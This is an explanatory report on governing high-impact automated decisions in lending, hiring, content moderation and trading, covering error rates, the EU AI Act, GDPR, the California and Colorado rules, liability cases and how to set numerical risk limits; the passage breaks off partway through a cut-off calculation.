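# Making high-impact automated decisions safe to run: numerical limits, safe stopping and the right to challenge

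## What high-impact automated decisions are and how they fail

A high-impact automated decision is one that a computer system makes or strongly shapes and that seriously affects a person's money, work or speech, or how orderly a market is. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to screen job applicants. Social media platforms use them to take down posts, and trading firms use them to send orders to exchanges. Some systems follow rules that a programmer wrote, but many now rely on machine learning, in which software derives rules from past cases.

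Content moderation shows the scale of automated decision-making. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, platforms must explain their moderation decisions to users and send the explanations to a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The register received about 3.8 billion explanations over 180 days in 2026, roughly 21 million a day, and platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The true share is probably higher. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked eight large platforms' entries for the second half of 2025 and found that Facebook and Instagram had marked none of theirs as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automation.

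### One application, from data to appeal

A hypothetical lender receives 500 loan applications each working day, or 10,000 a month, and refuses 3,000 a month. It bought its scoring software from a specialist company. That company is the provider, which builds or sells the system, and the lender is the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. The provider built the model by running a learning algorithm on records of past customers to find patterns that separate those who repaid from those who did not. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar loan system at a bank.

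Suppose a woman who earns 36,000 a year applies for a loan to replace her car, but a digit drops out between her payslip and the lender's database, and the record reads 3,600. The model turns that record into a score, the estimated probability that she will repay, and the false income lowers it. Her score falls below the cut-off the lender set in advance, so the system automatically declines the loan and closes the file within a second or so. The lender then sends her a notice, perhaps a letter that gives low income as the reason. If the letter is specific enough for her to spot the missing digit and tells her where to write, she can appeal. Someone at the lender can then correct the record and run the application again.

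A bank manager who saw an income of 3,600 on a car loan application would probably have asked about it. Caetano and colleagues point out that software flags such a figure only if somebody has programmed the check. An error in the input data can therefore carry through the score and the cut-off to a refusal before anyone who would recognise it sees it.

Hiring systems can work the same way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened 4.2 million applications for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. A model scored their play from 0 to 1, and a score under 0.5 produced the label "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got that label. The researchers treat it as a rejection because a typical position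 drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

The employers also helped shape these models, because each chose the current employees whose play served as the pattern of success. Most AI supply chains split responsibility in this way, and they split knowledge too. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that a developer knows its model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while the customer knows the use but may never hear about the limitations.

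According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. This is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people choose what to appeal and many who have a good case never do.

### Two kinds of error

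An adverse decision is one that goes against the person, such as a refused loan, a rejected application or a removed post. It is wrongful if a correct and complete review would not have led to it. The opposite error is missed harm, where the system lets through something it should have stopped.

| Field | Wrongful adverse decision | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The lender refuses someone whom a full review would have accepted | The lender grants a loan that the borrower plainly cannot afford |
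| Hiring | The system screens out a suitable candidate | The system recommends someone who cannot do the job |
| Moderation | The platform removes a post that breaks no rule | The platform leaves up a post that does |
| Trading | A safety check blocks a sound order | A faulty order reaches the market |

An automated decision is correct if it matches what a proper review would have decided on the evidence, whatever the outcome. A careful lender, for example, will still make some loans that go bad. Correctness also always depends on the standard used. When platforms report on their own removals, they judge them by their own rules, which may be poor.

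Moving the cut-off reduces one error and increases the other. If the lender demands a higher score, it makes fewer bad loans but turns away more people who would have repaid. A better model can reduce both errors, but for any given model somebody has to choose the balance. That person feels more pressure to avoid bad loans, which show up in the accounts, than wrongful refusals, which go unrecorded because an applicant who never got the money never had the chance to repay it. Employers likewise don't find out how the candidates they screened out would have performed.

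### Why a small error rate can matter

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, break its rules. Its filter correctly classifies 99% of the posts that break the rules and 99% of those that don't. It removes 9,900 of the bad posts and misses 100. It also removes 1% of the 9,990,000 acceptable posts, or 99,900. About 91% of the 109,800 removals are therefore wrong.

The cause is the base rate, the share of cases that deserve an adverse decision. When bad posts are this rare, 1% of the good posts is still ten times the number of bad ones. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of bad posts that the filter catches and *f* the share of good posts that it wrongly removes, the share of removals that are wrong is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*].

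Overall accuracy is nearly useless in these conditions. A filter that removed nothing would correctly classify 99.9% of the 10 million posts, more than the filter just described. Real figures show a similar pattern. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its automated moderation of users' content in late 2025, alongside a recall of 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches, so taken at face value, the filter misses nearly all of them. The low recall may be due as much to how YouTube counted as to the filter, but readers could not detect either problem from the accuracy figure alone.

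The 0.1% in the example is realistic. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity and sexual content that broke the rules made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21%. But it is not typical for 91% of removals to be wrong, as in the example. Meta reports that about 91% of its removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram are *correct*. To reach 90% while still catching 99% of bad posts, the invented filter could wrongly remove only about one lawful post in 9,000. One way to get closer to that is to remove only the posts that the system rates as almost certain to break the rules, but it then misses more harmful posts. In the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook's automated systems were right in 96% of their removals and caught 52% of what they should have.

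The size of an error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company wrongly removed less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content that people produced, but about one in ten of the pieces that it removed. The second figure is the one that matters to someone whose post was removed. Even if 99% of removals were correct, a million removals would still include about 10,000 wrongful ones, as the Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) note in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*.

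Lending has a much higher base rate, so a smaller share of refusals are wrong at the same accuracy. Suppose the example lender's system is also right 99% of the time, both on applicants who deserve a loan and on those who don't. Then about 70 of its 3,000 monthly refusals are wrongful, or 2.3%, whereas most of the 99% accurate filter's removals are mistakes. But the lender still wrongly refuses more than 800 people a year, and each of them loses more than someone whose post is wrongly removed.

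### What changes when a machine decides

People also make these decisions imperfectly. They get tired and have prejudices and interests of their own, and two loan officers may treat the same file differently. Software at least applies the same rule at any time of day. Organisations often don't know how good their human decisions are, because nobody has measured them.

An automated system can also repeat the same mistake across many cases, which Caetano and colleagues call error replication. When a front-line team makes the decisions, it limits how fast the organisation can decide, and one employee who keeps making the same error can affect only so many customers. Suppose the example lender had 20 loan officers, each handling 25 applications a day. An officer who misread a certain kind of payslip would mishandle some of those 25. If the fault were instead in the software that imports payslips,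 it would affect every such payslip among the day's 500 applications. If one application in ten included one, there would be 50 faulty records a day and 1,000 after a month of 20 working days, quite possibly before anyone had seen the first appeal.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes one such error. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images, and its software can automatically remove any post that matches one. A reviewer mistakenly put a cartoon about police violence into a bank meant for criminal organisations. The software then removed every copy it found, including one in a post that had been up for 16 months. Of the users affected, 215 appealed and 210 won, but these appeals corrected only individual removals, and the image stayed in the bank. The successful appeals also triggered an alert to Meta's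 engineers, but nobody had acted on it a month later, when the Board took up the case.

If an organisation finds a fault in software, it can correct the fault everywhere at once, which is hard to do with 20 loan officers.

Errors might also follow a person from one organisation to the next. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that if several banks relied on a single algorithm, an applicant rejected by one would be rejected by all. Bommasani and colleagues looked for this effect in hiring. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were rejected from all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate, the figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own comparison, which allows for how strict each position was, also found more total rejection than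 chance would produce. A likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so similar models were repeatedly applied to the same data.

Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out altogether. Some of the hiring evidence supports them. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. But real people apply to far fewer jobs. In a simulation with a more realistic range of choices, applicants needed 25 applications to push the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study did not test whether the games predict good work, so it shows repeated rejection but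 not how many of those rejections were errors.

### Why trading differs

A trading algorithm decides when to place an order, how much to buy or sell, at what price, and whether to change or cancel the order. Human traders made those choices for more than 250 years, according to the UK Government's *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*. The pipeline still runs from data through some kind of score to an action, but it doesn't end with a notice or an appeal, because usually nobody has applied for a decision.

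A faulty trading order can quickly lose the firm that sent it a great deal of money, as happened to the US broker Knight Capital in 2012, and it can also move prices for everyone else. In a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, cites both dangers as reasons for its guidance on pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that stop a bad order before it reaches the market. ESMA found that most firms had such checks, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. A person cannot review orders that are sent in fractions of a second, and other traders who lose money in a sudden price swing have no decision about them to contest. Protection in trading therefore has to come almost entirely from limits and the ability to stop.

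### Three requirements, and the case for meeting them early

Addressing these failures requires three things. The system needs a numerical limit on harm that someone can test before launch and enforce afterwards. It also needs a way to stop without causing serious damage. When a decision affects a person, that person needs contestability, which is the practical ability to learn of the decision, dispute it and get it changed. The law already requires parts of this, to different extents across the four fields.

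All three are easier to build in from the start than to add later. A limit chosen after the results are in can always be set so that the results pass. Agarwal and colleagues make a related complaint about the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to publish an accuracy figure but not to commit to a target beforehand, so there is no target to judge the figure against. The lender also needs evidence about the people it refuses, and that evidence will be thin or missing unless the lender arranges from the start for someone to review a sample of refusals.

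Stopping the system takes preparation, because the lender needs staff who can take over its decisions. If the lender switches the system off, 500 people a day will still want an answer. A lender that let its loan officers go when the software arrived cannot rehire and train them the same day. Appeals also take preparation, because they depend on knowing which data, model version and cut-off produced the refusal. If the system did not store these at the time, it may be impossible to reconstruct them a year later.

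Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how expensive it can be to correct automated decisions late. In 2015 the government began to recover welfare overpayments by matching benefit records against tax data. The calculation assumed that recipients had earned their income evenly over the year, which officials knew was often false. The system wrote to people first, then raised a debt against them if they didn't respond. Caetano and colleagues recount that, after a class action, the government agreed to repay more than A$750 million, pay compensation, and cancel over A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts. One case cannot show that prevention is always cheaper, but here a safeguard had already existed. Before 2015, staff had investigated a selection of the mismatches and satisfied themselves that an overpayment was real.

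## What the law requires before a system is launched, and of whom

No single law governs automated decisions in trading, credit, hiring and moderation. The European Union has the most detailed rules, spread over four laws. The AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to how much harm their use could do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any use of personal data. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, covers algorithmic trading, and the Digital Services Act covers online platforms. The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, but California and Colorado have rules that apply from 1 January 2027.

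| Field | Main rules and start dates | High-risk under the AI Act? | What must exist before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | MiFID II, 3 January 2018 | No | Documented tests, internal approval, and automatic checks that block faulty orders |
| Credit | GDPR, 25 May 2018; Colorado, 1 January 2027; AI Act, 2 December 2027 | Yes | A data protection impact assessment; in Colorado, a notice to applicants; from December 2027, the provider's conformity assessment and the lender's rights assessment |
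| Hiring | GDPR, 25 May 2018; California and Colorado, 1 January 2027; AI Act, 2 December 2027 | Yes | A data protection impact assessment; in California and Colorado, a notice to applicants; from December 2027, the provider's conformity assessment and trained overseers at the employer |
| Moderation | GDPR, 25 May 2018; Digital Services Act, in full from 17 February 2024 | No | Published terms that explain any automated moderation; a complaints channel, except at small platforms; a risk assessment at the largest |

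### Which fields are high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the uses listed in its Annex III include hiring and credit. The hiring entry covers systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates, or help decide promotions and dismissals. The credit entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, but not systems that detect financial fraud or score only companies. Trading and content moderation are not on the list, although ESMA notes that the list is reviewed every year.

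A provider can claim an exemption from high-risk classification by arguing that its system belongs to a listed field but does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a common format. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or financial position. The example lender's model profiles people, so it is high-risk. Providers that rely on the exemption must still register their systems in an EU database. The European Commission wanted to drop that requirement, but according to the law firm Cooley, the Parliament and the Council kept it and simplified the procedure.

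The high-risk duties for hiring and credit start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Some guides from August 2026 still give the old date. Cooley attributes the delay to the lack of finished technical standards, without which companies could not know how to show that they complied.

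Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if it is substantially modified after that date. According to Cooley, the provider can also keep selling copies of the same model if the design stays materially the same. The example lender might therefore use a system bought in 2026 for years without either it or the provider meeting the high-risk requirements.

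The definition of a modification matters because lenders retrain credit models as their customers and the economy change. In trading, ESMA already lists retraining as a change after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. Before it sells the system, the provider must identify and reduce the risks, check the quality of the training data and write technical documentation. It must also design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight and be accurate enough for its purpose. The system then goes through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets all these requirements. For hiring and credit systems, the provider does this check itself, with no outside inspector.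 The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark (the EU's label for products that meet its rules) and registers the system.

The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative, and the GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate. The lender, not the provider, would therefore be responsible for the missing digit in the car loan example.

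The law also treats a deployer as a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose that the original provider did not intend. An employer that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on all the provider's duties, and it would probably lack the technical documentation to meet them.

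### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system could harm and what the organisation will do about it. Under the GDPR, an organisation must complete one before it starts any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. One example in the regulation is the systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. This covers automated lending and hiring. In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If the risk is still high with all safeguards in place, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it goes ahead. The organisation does not have to publish the assessment, so the people affected will rarely see it.

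The AI Act requires some deployers to do a second assessment, of the system's effect on fundamental rights. Public bodies must do one, and so must companies that use AI to assess people's credit. Private employers usually do not have to, even though Annex III lists hiring alongside credit. The example lender would have to record how and how often it uses the system, which groups of people the system affects and how it could harm them. It would also have to record who oversees the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The lender would then have to notify the authority that enforces the Act.

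For content moderation, the nearest equivalent is in the Digital Services Act, which covers platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks to free expression, and consider how their moderation systems affect those risks. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. Unlike the GDPR's assessments, these eventually become public, along with an independent audit.

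Trading firms must instead assess themselves every year. According to ESMA, the self-assessment covers a firm's algorithms, its approval procedures and its plans for keeping the business running, and senior management must approve it. Firms must also test an algorithm before they deploy it.

US requirements differ by state. California requires businesses to complete a risk assessment before they start using automated technology for significant decisions. For uses that were already running when the rule took effect, the deadline is 31 December 2027. Colorado passed a similar requirement in 2024 but repealed it before it applied.

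### California and Colorado compared

The two states' rules take effect on the same date and use much of the same vocabulary, but they differ in scope. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them in detail, and the remaining information about Colorado's rules comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data | Anyone doing business in the state who uses such a system, whatever their size, including nonprofits |
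| How automated the decision must be | The system replaces human judgement, with no real human involvement | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Which decisions | Providing or denying finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | The same fields plus insurance and essential public services, and also prices or terms bad enough to limit access |
| Notice beforehand | Detailed: how the system works, which data affect the output, and how to opt out or ask for more | Brief: that the organisation uses such a system, and how to learn more |
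| Notice afterwards | On request: how the system used the person's data, and what it produced | Within 30 days of an adverse decision: what role the system played, and what rights the person has |

Neither state's rules cover trading, and Colorado's Act expressly excludes content moderation.

The difference in the second row probably matters most. According to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, critics feared that earlier drafts of California's rules would cover spreadsheets and calculators. The final version exempts a system if a person who understands its output also looks at other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's Act can apply even when a person makes the decision. An employer whose recruiters study a ranked list alongside the CVs would therefore probably be covered by Colorado's Act but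 not by California's rules.

California's list of decisions includes lending, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what people write on a loan application. Colorado's Act applies to various kinds of data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). If the example lender operated in both states, it would therefore have far more to do under Colorado's Act. It would have to explain the system's role to each of the 3,000 people it refuses every month. It could do this in the refusal letter that federal credit law already requires, if it added the missing details.

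California generally requires a business to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools used solely to assess whether someone can do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that used games like those of pymetrics might claim the exception, but would then need evidence that the games predict good work.

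### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Colorado's 2024 law, the first broad state law on AI in the United States, required risk management programmes, yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) recounts how it was replaced. Industry objected, and even the governor who signed it had reservations. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, failed to agree on changes, and replaced it in May 2026. The new Act omits all three duties, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, and concentrates on telling people about adverse decisions.

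The legislature left important details to the state's attorney general, including when a system "materially influences" a decision and so comes under the Act. His office published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). He adopted the rules on 19 November, six weeks before the Act takes effect, but they were still not final in early December (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

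Businesses complained mainly about time and cost. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this was not binding and gave companies nothing definite to plan around. He also pointed out that the state had published no estimate of the cost of complying with the draft rules, one of which would have made companies name every source of a person's data, including sources that only their suppliers dealt with. Banking and technology groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

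The Chamber's other main objection was to a presumption in the October draft that a system had influenced a decision whenever the person deciding had looked at its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer and an accurate system will often agree. The criticism is fair, but the adopted rule was no better for business. As Staney quotes it, the presumption applies once the employer has reviewed a score, rank or recommendation before or during the decision. The employer can rebut it with evidence that the person deciding carried out an independent review. If the employer fails to do so, the Act applies, but this does not mean the employer has discriminated.

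Consumer groups made the opposite complaint. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the draft rules as a step forward but argued that deployers could use parts of them to evade responsibility.

The Act gives some support to that worry. People who receive an adverse decision can ask for human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". They cannot sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

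The penalties are larger than that budget might suggest. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum at $20,000 per violation. If each faulty notice counted separately, one month of the example lender's refusals could in theory cost it $60 million, though a lender that corrected its notices within the 60 days would normally pay nothing. Both complaints can therefore be true, because the Act may be expensive for a company that takes it seriously, while a company that waits to see whether anyone notices may pay little.

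A lawsuit adds uncertainty. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court on 9 April 2026, before the repeal, so its original complaint attacked the 2024 law. The US Justice Department later intervened. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement of the new Act was also on hold. According to Staney, the court's order keeps it on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. At the start of December, Colorado's Act was due to apply from 1 January 2027 with its only enforcer, the attorney general, unable to act. Ignoring the Act would still be risky, because it covers every decision from that date and the attorney general might pursue earlier violations once the hold ends.

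### US banks, the United Kingdom and South Korea

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another federal bank regulator issued SR 11-7, guidance for American banks on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. They asked banks to keep a list of their models and to have people independent of the developers test each one, including models bought from outside. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance leaves out generative AI but still covers ordinary credit-scoring models. It is not law, and it mainly protects the bank, so a model that wrongly refused many good customers could pass its tests if the loans it approved were profitable.

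The United Kingdom has relaxed its rules on fully automated decisions. The EU's GDPR generally forbids an organisation to make a decision with serious effects by automated means alone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU. Since 5 February 2026, however, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make such decisions if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction still applies to sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender must still carry out a data protection impact assessment when the risk is high.

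South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in listed fields, and names hiring and loan screening as examples. A company must work out in advance whether its system is high-impact. If it is, the company must manage the risks, arrange human oversight, prepare to explain results and keep records. The law requires companies only to make an effort to carry out impact assessments. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

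### Who answers for a bought-in system

If the example lender's bought-in system wrongly refuses people, the law has to place the responsibility on the lender, the provider or both.

EU trading law places all the responsibility on the firm that uses an algorithm. ESMA's view is that an investment firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II even when it uses someone else's algorithm. Contracts can divide up testing, monitoring and record keeping, but they cannot transfer the responsibility. The firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Brokers that let clients trade through their systems must ensure that those clients comply too.

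This arrangement saves the regulator from working out whose fault a failure was, but it assumes that a firm can learn enough about a product someone else designed. ESMA accepts that firms sometimes lack direct control over a third-party system, and lets them meet some technical requirements through a binding promise from the supplier. If the promise is false, the firm still answers to the regulator. A large bank can probably insist on the access and guarantees it needs, but a small firm that buys a standard product may have to accept what the supplier offers.

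The GDPR also puts most of the responsibility on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the lender, but a company that sells credit scores can share it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The agency must then follow the rules on such decisions. A company that only licenses software for a lender to run is in a different position, because it does not score anyone itself.

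Colorado divides responsibility between the two companies. The provider, which the Act calls the developer, must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are and how to monitor it. The provider must also tell them about material updates. These duties address the split in knowledge that Reed and colleagues described.

In a lawsuit over discrimination, the court allocates fault between the provider and the deployer according to how much each contributed. The provider is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the provider intended, marketed or agreed to. If a rejected applicant won $100,000 and the court found the provider 70% at fault and the employer 30%, the provider would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the provider had gone bankrupt, the applicant might recover only the employer's $30,000, because the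 Act does not make each company liable for the whole sum unless existing law already does.

The Act also generally voids contract clauses that make one of the companies pay for the other's discrimination. A provider therefore cannot use its greater bargaining power to pass the whole risk to its customers, unless it gave them the required documents and they used the system in a way it never intended.

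The main federal test case on a provider's liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software and its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed. She reasoned that federal discrimination law also covers employers' agents, and that Workday could be one if employers had handed it their traditional task of rejecting candidates.

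In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim if they had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and its tools had denied them a recommendation. That group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law protects only existing employees, not job applicants, from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people. These rulings settle whether applicants may bring such a case against a provider, but they do not decide whether Workday's tools discriminated.

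## Setting a numerical limit on harm

A risk limit is a number, set in advance, that a specified kind of error or loss must not exceed, such as "no more than 2% of refusals may be wrongful". A requirement that a system be "accurate and fair" does not set a risk limit, because no test result could show that the system had failed it. The AI Act comes close to requiring risk limits for high-risk systems, but it lets companies choose the numbers.

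### What the law leaves open

*Article 9*, which the European Commission's page gives as amended in July 2026, requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through design as far as is technically feasible, and to add controls where design is not enough. The remaining risk, called the residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable" both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article does not say who judges this, but providers of hiring and credit systems carry out their own conformity assessments, so in practice they will decide whether the risk is acceptable.

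Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For the example lender's model, the metric might be the share of refusals that are wrongful, and the threshold might be 2%. Because the threshold must be "prior defined", the provider can't choose it after seeing the results. The provider could still choose 20% in advance, although a regulator could object that 20% was unsuitable for a credit model.

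The EU usually fills in this sort of detail with harmonised standards, technical documents that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The draft standard meant for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It describes how to arrive at the criteria, who in the company is responsible for them and what records to keep. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still conform to the standard.

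The draft is also some way from final. The drafting committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to a newsletter from the European trade union confederation (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13*, 2026). The formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment, opened in May 2026. In Germany the public could comment until 11 November, and the draft costs €173.40 or more, according to the German standards body's catalogue entry (DIN's *AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the high-risk duties begin. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

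Leaving the level open is understandable because the same standard has to serve credit models, exam-marking software and border control systems, and no single number would suit them all. Somebody still has to choose the level, though, and that choice is a judgement about whose losses matter and how much. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) warned in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that the Commission's original proposal scattered such judgements among companies, standards bodies and regulators, and that the results could lack democratic legitimacy. The concern persists, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

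### Working out the expected harm

A company that has to choose its own limit can start by estimating how much harm the system would do on average:

expected harm = number of decisions × chance of error × chance that the error takes effect uncaught × severity

The example lender makes 10,000 decisions a month. At the 99% accuracy assumed earlier, its system marks about 70 good applicants for refusal, or 0.7% of all applicants. If a second check catches one in seven of these errors before refusal letters go out, 60 wrongful refusals take effect. If each costs the applicant 200, perhaps in higher interest elsewhere or weeks without a car, the expected harm is 12,000 a month.

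Splitting the harm this way lets the lender see that it could halve the harm either by making half as many errors or by letting half as many through. The second may be much cheaper.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put this split into formal terms. For a single decision they write

E[Loss] = P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

P(*F*) is the probability that the system fails. P(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation *A*, and E[*S* | *H*] is the average severity of the harm when it happens. The level of automation runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three ratings: how much authority the system has, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. So a system that needs a person's approval at every step would still count as fully automated if nobody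 noticed its failures until long afterwards. The framework is Bayesian in that a firm can start with rough estimates of these probabilities and update them as incidents accumulate.

In their formula, Srivastava and Sah assume that harm comes only from failures that take effect. This leaves out harm the system does when it works as designed, for example if the lender's policy itself is unreasonable. They also assume that the level of automation does not change how often the model fails. They concede that this may be wrong, since a firm might test a highly automated system more carefully, or might trust the automation and test it less. Finally, they treat the chance of harm as equal to the chance that a failed output takes effect, which holds only if every such output does harm.

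In the paper's credit example, a lender receives 1,000 applications a month and has a failure rate of 3%, or 30 failures. With almost no human oversight, 85% of the failures take effect, causing 25.5 harmful decisions a month. With human review, the share falls to 15%, or 4.5 decisions. At $50,000 per harmful decision, review cuts the expected monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000. Review costs $100,000, less than a tenth of the $1,050,000 it saves.

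All of these figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on the $50,000 severity figure. That figure covers fines, legal costs and damage to the firm's reputation, so it measures the firm's loss, not the applicant's. If the severity were instead the $200 that a wrongful refusal costs an applicant in the example above, review would prevent about $4,200 of harm a month at a cost of $100,000, and the formula would not justify it. A firm that uses the formula therefore has to say whose loss it is counting.

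Srivastava and Sah have not tested the framework on real data. They estimate that a proper test would need more than 500 recorded incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation. They do apply the framework to Knight Capital's $440 million loss in 2012, and work backwards to a 98% chance of failure. This step is unconvincing because it treats one disaster as the average result of many similar software releases.

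An average also does not show how the harm is spread. Of the 60 people the lender wrongly refuses, 57 might lose 50 each while three lose 3,050 each, perhaps because they could not get to work without the car. The total is still 12,000. A lender that wants to protect people like those three needs a separate limit on severe cases.

### Choosing the cut-off

The cut-off decides which applicants the lender means to refuse, so the lender needs to settle it before it can count departures from it. Suppose that a good loan earns the lender 300 and a default loses it 2,700. If an applicant's probability of default is *p*, the expected profit from approving the loan is

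300 × (1 − *p*) − 2,700 × *p* = 300 − 3,000*p*

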